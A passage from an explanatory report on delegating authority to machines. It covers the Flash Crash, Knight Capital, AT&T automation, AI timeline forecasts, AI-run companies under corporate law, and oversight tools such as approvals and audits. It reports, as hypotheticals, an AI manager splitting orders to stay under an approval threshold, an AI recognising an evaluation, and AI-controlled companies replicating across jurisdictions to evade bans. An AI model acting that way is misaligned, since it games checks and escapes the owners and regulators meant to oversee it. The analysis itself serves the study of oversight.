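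That instruction treats heavy trading as a sign that there are plenty of buyers. If 10,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, the algorithm would aim to sell about 900 in the next. If fast traders then passed the same contracts among themselves until volume reached 50,000, it would aim to sell 4,500, even though no new buyer had appeared.

| New York time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 p.m. | The fund's algorithm starts selling. |
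| 2:41–2:44 | High-frequency trading firms, which had bought some of the contracts, sell about 2,000 of them. The E-Mini falls by 3%. |
| 2:45:13–2:45:27 | These firms trade over 27,000 contracts but add only about 200 to their holdings. The price falls another 1.7%. |
| 2:45:28 | An automatic control at the Chicago futures exchange pauses E-Mini trading for five seconds. |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes. The price steadies and soon starts to recover. |
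| 2:51 | The fund's algorithm stops, having sold more than half of its contracts after the worst of the fall. |
| 3:00 | Most shares are back near their earlier prices. |

In five seconds, some selling pressure eased and more buyers appeared, though nobody had time to work out what had gone wrong.

A separate crisis in individual shares began just as the E-Mini recovered. Many trading firms had set their systems to stop if prices moved too far, so that staff could assess the situation before trading resumed. The staff couldn't tell whether the prices were real or a data error, and some feared a catastrophe they hadn't yet heard about. Many firms stayed out of the market. Some traded by hand, but volume had risen nearly tenfold and they could keep up with only some of their usual shares.

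With so few buyers left, some shares sold for a penny. Those trades used "stub quotes", placeholder prices that firms post to meet a duty to quote when they don't want to trade. Procter & Gamble, one of the largest US companies, was down 23% at one point and 36% a minute later. Berman (2010), an SEC adviser, remarked in the speech *Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash* that no one could find $25 million in the whole market to buy its shares at the 23% discount. People had taken back control from their machines, as the safeguards were meant to ensure, and their caution made the fall worse.

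Berman found that 17 high-frequency firms accounted for 40–50% of the dollar volume in shares that day, about the same as usual. He concluded that they had joined the wave of selling but hadn't started it. The SEC took about three months to assemble the share-trading data, and the findings came out almost five months after a crash that lasted under half an hour. Even then the account was incomplete. In 2015 US prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in London, with placing fake orders that had contributed to the crash. He later pleaded guilty to fraud and to placing such orders.

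### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital, a broker that handled about 10% of trading in US shares, lost over $460 million on 1 August 2012 because of a mistake in a software update. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the failure back nine years.

Knight's order router split customers' large orders into small ones and sent them to exchanges. In 2003 Knight stopped using one of the router's functions, called Power Peg, but left the code on its servers. In 2005 Knight moved the counter that Power Peg relied on to detect when an order was complete, and nobody tested whether the old code still worked. In late July 2012 a technician installed new software on seven of the router's servers but missed the eighth. The new software reused a signal that had once switched on Power Peg.

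From 8:01 am on 1 August, Knight's system sent staff 97 automatic emails with the words "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them. When the market opened at 9:30, the eighth server began processing customers' orders with the old code. It had no working counter, so it kept buying and selling after each order was complete. The router turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks within about 45 minutes.

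Senior staff saw unusual holdings build up as soon as the market opened. The account holding them had a $2 million limit, but nothing stopped trading when they exceeded it. The monitoring screen didn't display the limit, and it lagged when trading was heavy. While the router kept running, engineers tried to fix it by removing the new software from the seven servers that were working properly. This activated Power Peg on those servers too.

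Knight ended up owning about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and owing about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't have. It lost about $10 million for each minute of the malfunction. The following July it merged with another trading firm, GETCO. It also agreed to pay a $12 million penalty in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under a rule requiring brokers to control the risks of their market access.

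The SEC concluded that having a second technician check the installation could have prevented the episode. Firms have an incentive to drop a review when others bear the losses from errors, but Knight bore an enormous loss itself and still hadn't required this cheap check. Ten months earlier, it had lost nearly $7.5 million when a trading desk mistakenly used test data in the live market. It fixed that fault without asking whether its other systems could also send bad orders.

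### What people still controlled

People no longer approved each trade, but they could set limits in advance, pause the market, cancel trades afterwards and switch systems off. Whether these powers were useful depended on details that a description of "human oversight" can easily miss.

A limit has to stop the machine automatically. Knight's $2 million limit relied on somebody knowing the figure, noticing the breach and deciding what to do. A simple program that compared the orders entering the router with those leaving it could have caught the error almost at once.

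A trading pause works best if everybody pauses together. On 6 May the New York exchange slowed trading in Procter & Gamble at 2:45:52, but CME Group, which runs the Chicago futures exchange, notes that the share price kept falling as orders went to other venues. CME has an interest in drawing attention away from its own market, but Berman also thought that firms had done harm by pausing at different times. He compared it to a stadium where half the crowd stands and half sits, so many people can't see.

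After the crash, exchanges began a trial of common circuit breakers, which automatically paused trading in a share everywhere if its price moved by 10% within five minutes. The trial first covered the S&P 500 and later about 1,000 large companies. In the first few months, the breakers paused trading in about a dozen shares. A common rule removes the risk that a firm will lose business to its competitors by pausing alone.

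Trades can be reversed only if some authority has the power to cancel them. After the market closed on 6 May, the exchanges and the brokers' regulator cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels. They did not cancel trades for investors who had sold at a smaller discount, for example 50%.

Switching a system off is the simplest form of control, but people need to know when to do it. Knight's engineers had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. They may also have hesitated because disconnecting the router would have interrupted service to customers. On 6 May, firms did switch off their systems, and the market then had to operate without their trading.

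### Factories and telephone exchanges

Jones points out that electricity and computers each took about 50 years to change the economy. A steam-powered factory usually had one large engine that drove every machine through shafts and belts, often across several floors. Many owners first replaced the engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts, which saved relatively little. The larger gains came when each machine had its own motor, because owners could then put the factory on a single floor and arrange the machines in the order of the work.

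Electric motors supplied less than 5% of mechanical power in US factories around 1900 and only a little over half by 1920. The better layout that motors allowed often required a new building, and few owners would abandon a working factory to get it. In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economic historian Paul David used this delay to explain why computers had done so little for productivity by then.

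Telephone companies took even longer to automate a single job. Operators connected calls by plugging cables into a switchboard, and they once made up over half of the workforce at the American telephone company AT&T. *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) notes that inventors had produced a mechanical switch by the 1880s. AT&T began to replace operators only in the late 1910s and did not finish until the 1970s.

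AT&T was the largest US company for most of the century and could easily afford the machines. Automation was difficult because operators were involved in nearly everything else the company did. Feigenbaum and Gross found that AT&T had to adapt both the company and the technology before automation could start. Even then, mechanical switching paid off only in larger markets, presumably in part because manual work got harder as exchanges grew. An exchange with 100 subscribers has 4,950 possible connections, and one with 10,000 has about 50 million.

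In Jones and Tonetti's model of past automation, a firm switches a task to a machine as soon as the machine is cheaper than a worker. AT&T's history suggests that the price of the machine can be a small part of the cost of switching.

The slow pace protected some workers more than others. Feigenbaum and Gross, in *Answering the Call of Automation*, compared US cities that automated at different times. Young women who entered the workforce later were no less likely to have a job, because clerical and service work grew. But although the occupation took fifty years to automate, operators in a particular exchange could still have very little notice. Ten years after a city automated, its former operators were more likely to be in lower-paid work or to have stopped working.

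### What set the pace

Trading was easy to hand over to machines because its information was already numerical. A program can read the share, price and quantity in an order without anyone interpreting them. Telephone operators worked from spoken requests, so machines could take over only once callers could dial numbers themselves. The cleaning-supplies wholesaler is in between, because its stock counts are numbers but its buyer also knows things that aren't in them, such as which supplier exaggerates.

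Trading firms also found out quickly whether a program worked. If it lost money on small trades, its owner could see that within a day, adjust it and try again the next day. A factory owner had to put up a building first and might wait years to learn whether it was profitable. Quick results let trading firms experiment cheaply, but gave them little warning of rare faults. Knight's old code did no harm for years, until somebody accidentally switched it on.

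Having to reorganise slowed all these changes, but new organisations could avoid much of that work. DTB had no trading pit to close, and a company building its first factory had no shafts to tear out. AT&T, by contrast, had to keep millions of telephones working while it changed the system behind them, and for most of that time it had few competitors pushing it to move faster.

Rules could delay a change for years and then allow it to happen quickly. In both New York and Frankfurt, electronic trading already worked well when regulators changed the rules, and most of the business moved within about four years. Steady technical progress can therefore be followed by a sudden transition in one industry. Governments as well as competition influenced the timing, and in these cases governments sped up the change.

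### How general-purpose AI differs

A trading algorithm does a narrow job, and the people it replaced could move to writing the programs, setting the limits and investigating the failures. General-purpose AI could do much of that work too. If one AI places a wholesaler's orders, a second sets the spending limits and a third investigates mistakes, people may not keep the supervisory role they kept in finance.

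General-purpose AI may also need less preparation. It can read a supplier's email or listen to a telephone call, so firms don't have to turn everything into numbers first. It could also plan the kind of reorganisation that slowed AT&T, by tracing which other jobs depend on the one about to change. For these reasons, fifty years looks too long as a forecast for office work, though new warehouses and power lines will still take time to build.

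Most business decisions, unlike trades, can wait for a person's approval. Companies might still remove people from these decisions to save money, but an owner or a government that wanted to keep a person involved could do so far more easily than in trading.

The safeguards would be harder to copy. A stock exchange sees every order it handles, can stop all its traders at once and can reverse a trade the same evening. No institution can do this for hiring, lending or purchasing across millions of firms, and many of those decisions can't be undone. If the wholesaler's AI sends a hotel the wrong chemical, the hotel may have poured it on the floor before anyone can intervene. A hospital can't pause for five seconds in the middle of an operation, and a manager who discovers that an AI has been rejecting good applicants for three years can't restore the time those people lost.

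## Forecasts and expert surveys of the speed of change

Computers took over share trading within about four years of a rule change, while telephone companies took half a century to replace their operators. Forecasts for AI vary almost as widely. Some forecasters expect AI that can do nearly all office work in 2027, while others expect it around 2050 or later. Forecasts of AI's effect on output and jobs vary less and are mostly modest.

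### A median date of 2050

In April and May 2026, a panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments) forecast when artificial general intelligence would arrive. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a median forecast of 2050 for the experts and 2047 for the superforecasters.

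To count as AGI, a system must be on sale and cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. In every mainly non-physical occupation, it must also outperform a professional at the 90th percentile of 2025 performance on at least 90% of the job's useful non-physical tasks.

Panellists forecast the dates on the assumption that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that AGI existed. The median probability they gave to this was 80% in both groups. On that assumption, experts saw a 25% chance of AGI by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Without it, someone who held all these median views would give AGI a 20% chance by 2039 and a 40% chance by 2050, and would reach even odds in the late 2050s.

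Under the definition's cost limit, AGI could arrive before it is cheap enough to replace workers. If a wholesaler's buyer costs $40 an hour, an AI that does her job for $200 an hour meets the definition, but the owner has no reason to switch. If the AI's cost then halved every year, it would become cheaper than the buyer in a little over two years. The panel's date could also be later than AGI's actual arrival, since experts might argue for years about whether a system qualified.

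### What economists expect by 2050

Karger and colleagues tried to separate AI's abilities from its economic effects. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they asked 69 economists, 52 AI specialists, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public which of three scenarios the world would most resemble in 2030, and what would happen to the US economy.

In the moderate scenario, AI manages complex business roles and finishes coding tasks that would take a person five days. In the rapid one, AI runs businesses as well as a competent chief executive, and robots do nearly all household and industrial tasks faster than people. Economists gave the moderate scenario a 47% chance of being the closest match to what happens, and the rapid one 14%. These percentages are not the chances that everything in a scenario will come true.

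| Economists' median forecast | Overall | In the rapid scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in US output | 2.5% a year | 3.5% a year |
| US output in 2050 | $43.7 trillion | $54.7 trillion |
| Adults working or looking for work in 2050 | 58% | 55% |

The share of adults working or looking for work was 62.6% in 2025. In the rapid scenario, economists attributed about half of the fall in this share, or 10 million jobs, to AI.

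At 3.5% annual growth, the economy would double in 20 years. At 7%, the top of the range that economists considered 80% likely in the rapid scenario, it would double in ten years, which is still slower than the four-year doubling that Christiano's "slow" takeoff requires.

Economists explained their caution by noting that electricity and computers took decades to raise productivity, that power plants and data centres take years to build, and that the population is ageing. These delays explain a small effect in 2030 better than one in 2050, because by then firms in the rapid scenario would have had capable robots for twenty years.

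In that scenario, economists also expect the richest tenth of Americans to hold 80% of the country's wealth by 2050, a share last seen in 1939. If work gave people less influence over the economy, their influence would depend more on what they owned, and most people would own very little.

### *AI 2027* and its revisions

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a much faster scenario, in which an AI company goes from fully automated coding to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, during 2027. The scenario has two endings, one in which developers keep racing and one in which they slow down.

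The AI 2027 group considered 2027 the most likely year, but their median estimates were later. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Scott Alexander suggested reading their scenario as "80th percentile" fast, which would mean about a one-in-five chance of events moving faster.

Detail also makes a scenario less likely to come true, as co-author Eli Lifland acknowledges in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). If a scenario has ten independent details, each with a 90% chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is about 35%.

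The group has since moved its dates in both directions. One milestone it tracks is the point at which a leading AI company would rather dismiss all its human programmers than stop using AI for programming. In April 2026, Kokotajlo's median for this moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, gave these dates for the same milestone:

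| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The three share a model and much of their evidence, yet Kokotajlo's and Lifland's 90% dates are forty years apart.

In autumn 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI had caused about 80% of the acceleration. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues responded in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) by again moving their forecast dates earlier. They all now think AI will probably surpass human AI researchers in 2027, and they see a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Both forecasts assume nobody deliberately slows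 development.

Even on its most aggressive settings, their August model had put the chance of such a large speed-up by November below 4%. That is a good reason for them to change their minds, but also a reason to be wary of the same model's new dates. Simpler extrapolations, which don't depend on the full model, mostly give dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028.

Tadepalli (2026) objects in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* that METR's evidence is only about AI research. AI could become superhuman at improving AI and still lack the data it needs for other work. For example, nobody has recorded most of what a wholesaler's salespeople say to hotel managers. Tadepalli also thinks more computing power for experiments probably contributed to the acceleration.

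Others have moved in the same direction as Lifland's group. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030 and that Paul Christiano thinks AI could take over within six to twelve months.

AI that can automate all white-collar work is close to the panel's definition of AGI, so Lifland's group and the panel disagree about nearly the same event. The panel answered before METR's report, and some of its members would presumably give earlier dates now. But to match Lifland's group, the panel would have to change its forecast from roughly a 20% chance by 2039 to at least a 35% chance by the end of 2027.

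### Researchers inside and outside the AI companies

Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). The group included seven people at leading AI companies, four who had left such companies, and nine at universities. The interviews covered whether AI that improves AI could lead to explosive growth in AI's abilities, which is a separate question from explosive economic growth.

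Company researchers mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research through steady improvement. Academics more often thought it would take a breakthrough, and they were more sceptical of an intelligence explosion. Fifteen of the 25 researchers distinguished between coming up with research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected the first to be harder to automate.

The interviewees offered several explanations for the split. Company researchers had watched AI overcome one supposed limit after another, and their managers encouraged them to discuss where it might lead. Academics are rewarded for criticism, and some feared looking like cranks. Sceptics replied that companies have investors to impress, and several company researchers noted that believers are more likely to join such firms. If company researchers are more confident because they have seen more, outsiders should take their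 forecasts seriously, but if the reason is that companies attract believers, the researchers' agreement with one another is weaker evidence than it looks.

Most interviewees expected AI to go from being a tool to running whole research projects by itself. One professor predicted that people would then "become the bottleneck" and that companies would try to remove them. This prediction applies the competition argument to the companies that build AI.

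Businesses outside the AI companies might not get these systems straight away. Of the 20 interviewees with a clear view, half expected companies to keep models that can do AI research for their own use, and a fifth expected a public release. One estimated that $100,000 of computing power might do research worth $1 million in salaries, so a company would gain more by using it internally than by selling it to customers. But interviewees pointed out that AI companies need revenue to keep their investors. If a company held its best model back for two years and then released it, ordinary firms would face two years of progress at once.

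Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers, choosing many of them because they had published on related subjects, and 25 took part. The results therefore reflect the views of those 25 people better than the views of the field as a whole.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

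| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Software task AI can finish with 80% reliability, by the end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (survey of over 1,000 AI researchers) | September 2026 |
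| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of the largest AI company in September 2026 | $38 billion (*AI 2027*) | About $65 billion |
| Large effects on GDP and employment by late 2026 | No (most forecasters) | None yet |

Many of these misses may have the same cause. AI began to improve faster in 2024, and Todd says he often predicted something halfway between the new trend and the old one. The table is therefore closer to one test of the forecasters than to six separate tests, and the most optimistic forecasters would look worse if progress slowed.

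One-year forecasts can be quite accurate. Epoch AI found that the median respondent to a survey about 2025 predicted a FrontierMath score of 40%, and the result was 40.7%. The worst miss was on Cybench, a cybersecurity test, where the median forecast was 20 percentage points too low. Longer forecasts have done worse. According to Gizmodo, AI experts in 2022 expected AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, but it did so in 2025.

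Todd's rule of thumb is that what company leaders expected within six months took six to 18 months, a delay of at most a year. If the same ratio applied to longer forecasts, something they promised in five years could take 15. For AI's abilities over the next year or two, company leaders and AI experts seem to deserve more trust than superforecasters, with some allowance for delay. The record is too short to show whose forecasts for 2040 or 2050 to believe.

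*AI 2027* has also had mixed results. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that AI was progressing at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and the group raised this to 70–90% in August. At 65%, the scenario's year of explosive progress would instead run from late 2027 to mid-2029. However, the 65% mostly reflected benchmark scores and data centres. According to a discussion on the blog Second Thoughts, the group's estimate of how much AI was speeding up real work was 17% of what they had predicted. By November, Lifland and colleagues estimated from METR's report that AI's contribution to the speed of progress was five months ahead of the scenario. Either AI became far more useful to researchers within a few months, or at least one of these estimates was badly wrong.

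### From benchmarks to authority

None of the results in Todd's comparison measures how much authority firms have given to AI. Benchmarks have published scores and companies record their revenue, but there is no similar figure for AI's authority over business decisions, so nobody can yet show a good record of forecasting it.

AI companies' revenue is a poor measure of how much decision-making has passed from people to AI. A wholesaler pays roughly the same fee for its AI whether its human buyer approves every order or none, so a forecaster could predict AI companies' sales perfectly and still be wrong about who places the orders. Revenue would be more informative if firms paid only for decisions that AI made alone, but much of it now comes from programmers and office workers who check the AI's output.

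A few AI companies largely determine how fast models improve, and their researchers see next year's models before anyone else. But millions of business owners decide whether to let AI act without approval, and their banks, insurers and governments can influence that choice. An AI researcher may know no more about these people than a wholesaler does.

AI has improved sooner than people expected, but that alone does not mean authority will pass to AI sooner than they expect. Forecasters who predicted little change in GDP and employment have been right so far. But national economies rarely change much in 18 months, so this was an easy prediction and is weak evidence of whether the same forecasters would foresee a large change.

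Some forecasts cover adoption. Gizmodo reports that experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expect AI to assist with 18% of US work hours by 2030. Todd puts the share of work tasks done with AI's help at 5.7% at the end of 2025, compared with the 4% that most forecasters had expected. However, assistance can be as minor as correcting the spelling in an email.

Researchers could ask forecasters directly how much authority AI will have. For example, they could ask what share of US wholesalers will let AI place a $10,000 order without approval at the end of 2028, and a yearly survey of wholesalers could later provide the answer. They could also use Karger and colleagues' method and ask what the share would be if AI could run a business as well as a competent chief executive. A low estimate would mean that forecasters expected something other than the limits of AI's ability, such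 as the law or owners' caution, to keep people in charge.

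## Company law and the oversight of AI managers

Company law would do little to keep people in charge of businesses if AI could run them as well as a competent chief executive. It usually requires a corporation to have at least one human director, though some American companies may not need even that, and it sets no general limit on how many decisions a director can leave to AI. Rules about particular decisions, such as hiring, and rules about who pays for harm are more likely to slow delegation.

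### A company with no people in it

An AI-only organisation with a human owner is legally unremarkable, because a company doesn't have to employ anyone. It is less clear whether a company could exist without human owners either. Bayern (2014), in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC*, argued that it could. The argument relies on the limited liability company (LLC), a flexible American form of business whose owners, called members, run it under a private operating agreement. Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, gives four steps:

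1. A founder sets up an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. The founder adopts an operating agreement that commits the company to do whatever an AI system decides.
3. The founder transfers the AI system's hardware and software to the company.
4. The founder leaves.

When an AI runs a company, the AI decides what the company does, and the company can own property, make contracts and go to court. The AI needs no legal rights of its own, because the company is the legal person. The state can still regulate the company, sue it or dissolve it.

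The lawyer Matthew Scherer objects to the last step, arguing that an LLC without members is no longer an LLC and that courts would reject the whole scheme as absurd. Bayern replies that Virginia already lets people form an LLC before it has any members. Under a model statute, an LLC that loses its last member has 90 days to find another before it must dissolve, and Bayern thinks the operating agreement can change that period. However, memberless LLCs normally stay inactive until their creators want to use them, so laws that allow them are weak evidence that legislators meant to let such a company do business indefinitely without members.

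Even if Scherer is right about this, the founder could get much the same result. The founder could make two LLCs members of each other and then leave both, so that each is the other's only member. Or the company could have human members who can't act. In Bayern's example, an LLC has 1,000 scattered members and any change needs 990 votes, but 20 members have accepted a small payment to always vote no. Only one state has to allow such a structure, because other states apply the law of the state where a company is registered to its internal affairs.

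Bayern also asks who would bring the case. Suppose an LLC buys a house for $350,000, and the neighbours learn eight months later, when the house is worth $390,000, that an AI runs the company. Nobody has obviously lost anything, so a court would have little reason to undo the sale. That seems right for honest trade, but a court would examine the company's legal structure more closely if the company had hurt somebody.

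*Algorithmic Entities* (LoPucki, 2018) extends the argument to ordinary corporations. The Delaware Code requires every director to be human, but it lets a corporation's charter give the board's powers to another party. LoPucki tested this by forming a Delaware corporation managed by an LLC instead of a board. The state registered it, though registration does not show that a court would uphold the arrangement.

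LoPucki considers AI-controlled companies dangerous and expects them to do best in crime, since nobody can imprison an AI and it can copy itself. If an AI registered a copy of its company in each of ten jurisdictions, and each jurisdiction had a 90% chance of banning such companies, one copy would survive on average. If the ten decisions were independent, the chance that at least one copy survived would be 65%. Governments would also struggle to find these companies, because most American states don't know who controls the companies they register. Congress passed a law in 2021 that required companies to report their real owners to the Treasury, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States.

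The weak point in this scenario is the founder's motive, because the owner of a profitable wholesaler has no reason to give it to its own software. Daniel Häusermann, in a reply to Bayern that LoPucki quotes, expects more demand for AI-run companies that serve human aims, such as profit or charity, than for companies with no human beneficiaries. A criminal or an idealist might still create an ownerless company, and an AI with its own aims might persuade someone to create one. For most of the economy, a human owner who has stopped paying attention seems the more likely problem.

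### Human directors and AI personhood

California and Nevada, like Delaware, require human directors, according to *Why Your Next Director Might Not Be An LLC*. Britain's *Companies Act 2006* requires at least one human director, though other companies can fill the remaining seats. Daeenabi, in the *Hastings Law Journal*, argues that American companies should be allowed to appoint AI directors.

That change might make less difference than it seems. *Algorithms as Legal Entities* discusses VITAL, a program said to have a seat on a company's board, though it only gave advice and people made the decisions. An LLC can reverse those roles by committing itself to follow an algorithm, with people acting for it only as a formality.

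Several states have passed laws against AI personhood, but these don't prevent such an arrangement.

| State | What the law or bill does |
|---|---|
| Idaho, 2022 | Forbids granting personhood to AI |
| North Dakota, 2023 | Defines "person" for the purpose of reading state law |
| Utah, 2024 | Forbids government bodies to grant or recognise legal personhood in AI |
| Tennessee, 2026 | Excludes AI, algorithms, software and machines from the definition of "person" |
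| Ohio, bill only | Would deny AI personhood and bar it from serving as an officer, director or manager |

AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) counts the first four as bans. However, according to Liebman's *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (2026), North Dakota removed the prohibition from its bill and passed only a definition, and Tennessee's law also relies on a definition. All of these laws leave corporations as legal persons, and AI Frontiers notes that they don't address whether something that isn't a person can run one. According to *Legal personhood corporate ownership and formation*, Utah and Tennessee also allow companies to govern themselves by smart contract, a program that carries out an agreement automatically.

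In Tennessee House Republicans' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026), the sponsors of Tennessee's law cited AI chief executives as one of their reasons for it. Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* would address them directly by voiding any appointment of an AI as chief executive. The bill was still in a House committee in spring 2026. Even if it passed, an owner could appoint herself manager and approve whatever the AI proposed.

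### Eight hours a year

Directors owe the company care and loyalty. In Delaware they must make a good-faith effort to set up a system that reports the company's main risks to them, and must respond to its warnings. In 2019 the state's supreme court let a shareholder sue the directors of Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people, because the board seemed to have no system for monitoring food safety. But a Delaware corporation can excuse its directors from paying damages for mere carelessness. A director who reads an AI manager's reports and asks a few questions would probably not have to pay damages, even if she understands little of what the AI does.

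Contracts need even less human involvement. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every American state has adopted, two computer systems can form a binding contract without any person reviewing it. Banks are stricter, because US rules generally require them to identify each person who owns at least 25% of a company and one individual with significant responsibility for running it. An ownerless LLC would have to find someone to fill the second role or do without a bank, which is why Bayern's first essay emphasized Bitcoin.

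The cleaning-supplies wholesaler could meet all these requirements with very little human work. Its owner makes herself the only director, gives the bank her passport, signs the tax return and authorises the AI to buy, price and hire within a budget. She spends two hours each quarter reading the AI's report. If the AI makes 100,000 decisions a year, her eight hours of reading average about 0.3 seconds per decision.

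LoPucki describes nominee directors, who sit on boards for a fee and do as the client tells them. Two of them each held more than 4,000 directorships, so working 2,000 hours a year would leave less than half an hour a year for each company. The law requires these directors to act in the company's interests, but their contracts often require them to follow instructions and resign on request. LoPucki thinks an AI that controlled a company's shares could easily hire nominee directors.

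If a company's directors usually follow another person's instructions, British law can treat that person as a "shadow director". AI isn't legally a person, so the rule would presumably apply to whoever controlled the AI, but an ownerless company might have nobody who does.

### An owner who knows less than the manager

A company's owner (the principal) relies on a manager (the agent) who knows more about the business and may want something different. Economists call this the principal-agent problem. Owners deal with it by giving human managers shares and bonuses and by threatening to dismiss them, and managers who commit serious crimes can go to prison. These incentives and penalties are unlikely to work in the same way on an AI.

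An owner has other advantages over an AI manager, though. She can give a copy of it a thousand chances to cheat before she appoints it, and she can keep a record of everything it does, which no human applicant would agree to. The test is less useful if the AI recognises it, as Claude Fable 5.2 recognised the vending simulation. The developer may also update the model after the test, so the manager placing orders may not be the one that passed.

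*Transformative AI and Firms*, a National Bureau of Economic Research chapter by Chatterji, Rock and Talamàs, starts from the idea that companies are organised to save experts' time. Junior staff handle routine problems and send only the unusual ones up, which economists call management by exception. This account suggests why an AI manager would be hard to supervise, though the chapter doesn't model one as an agent. If the AI knows more than the board, sending the hardest decisions up no longer puts them in front of an expert, and the directors would have the right to decide the cases they understood least.

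Chatterji and colleagues also describe "machine-tacit knowledge", things a machine has learned but can't explain. Copying the model transfers this knowledge to another AI, but people can't learn it that way. The wholesaler's AI might correctly predict that a supplier is about to fail but be unable to give the owner a reason she could check. If it is right 19 times out of 20, she will probably stop asking for reasons, and she will have no good way to tell which prediction is wrong. Research on interpreting AI models could make such predictions easier to check.

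### Budgets, approvals, audits and dismissal

A board that meets every three months can't follow an AI manager's work as it happens. At 400 decisions a day, the wholesaler's AI makes about 25,000 between meetings. If it also reprices 3,000 products every hour, it sets another 6.5 million prices. The board has to rely on limits it sets beforehand and checks it makes afterwards.

Suppose the firm gives the AI $300,000 a month to spend on stock. A human buyer would take most of the month to spend that, so the owner might notice a bad pattern in the second week. An AI could spend it all in an hour. A daily limit of $15,000 would fix this, but a budget controls only the money that goes out. It doesn't stop the AI from agreeing to a bad three-year contract or promising a hotel something the firm can't deliver.

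The board could require approval for any order above $10,000, much as Steve-001's owner must approve its largest decisions. The table shows a hypothetical case in which 1% of decisions need approval and one manager works only on approvals for eight hours a day.

| Decisions a day | Decisions that need approval | Time for each |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 4 | 2 hours |
| 4,000 | 40 | 12 minutes |
| 40,000 | 400 | 72 seconds |

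As the number of decisions grows, the firm has to hire more approvers, accept rubber-stamping or raise the spending threshold above which a person must approve an order. The AI can also get around the threshold by splitting a $45,000 order into five orders of $9,000. It may do this without intending to deceive anyone, because it has learned that small orders go through faster.

Audits work better than that for large numbers of decisions. If 1% of decisions are bad, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one, whether the AI made 100,000 decisions or 100 million. Rare faults are harder to catch. If one decision in 10,000 is bad, the same sample has only a 3% chance of including one. A firm whose AI makes 100,000 decisions a year would then miss about ten bad ones, which it might survive, but at 100 million decisions it would miss about 10,000. The auditor must also recognise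 a bad decision when she sees it, which is harder if she has never done the job herself.

Dismissing an AI is legally simple, since it has no employment contract and can't sue, but the owner still needs a replacement. Another copy of the same AI would have the same faults, a different model would have to learn the business, and the person who used to do the buying may have retired. The replacement also has to be ready quickly, because the firm can't stop ordering while the board looks for one. An owner who keeps a tested backup and runs the business on it one day a month is in a much stronger position than one who only has the right to dismiss the AI.

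### Human oversight in the European Union

The EU's AI Act requires effective human oversight of AI systems, but only for those it classes as "high-risk". Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand a system's limits, watch for their own tendency to trust it too much, override its output and stop it. Article 26 requires an organisation that uses such a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority.

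High-risk uses include choosing job applicants, deciding on promotions and dismissals, and judging whether a person is creditworthy. The wholesaler's AI would therefore need human oversight when it rejected an applicant for a warehouse job. It generally wouldn't need oversight when it ordered floor cleaner or set prices for hotels, so the duty wouldn't cover most of the firm's decisions. Even for high-risk uses, the Act doesn't generally require a person to approve each decision. The main exception is remote biometric identification, where two people must usually confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

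Under the Act, these duties were originally due to begin on 2 August 2026 for uses such as hiring. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to 2 December 2027 at the latest. A postponement would give employers more time to hand over hiring decisions to AI before the duties took effect.

Firms with AI managers would still have to follow EU data-protection law. Since 2018 it has restricted decisions that are based solely on automated processing and seriously affect a person, with exceptions such as explicit consent. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice considered a German company that calculated credit scores and left the final decision to lenders. The court held that producing the score could itself count as the automated decision if the lender relied heavily on it. A firm therefore can't be sure of escaping the rule by having an employee click "approve" on an AI's decisions.

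### Who pays when an AI manager causes harm

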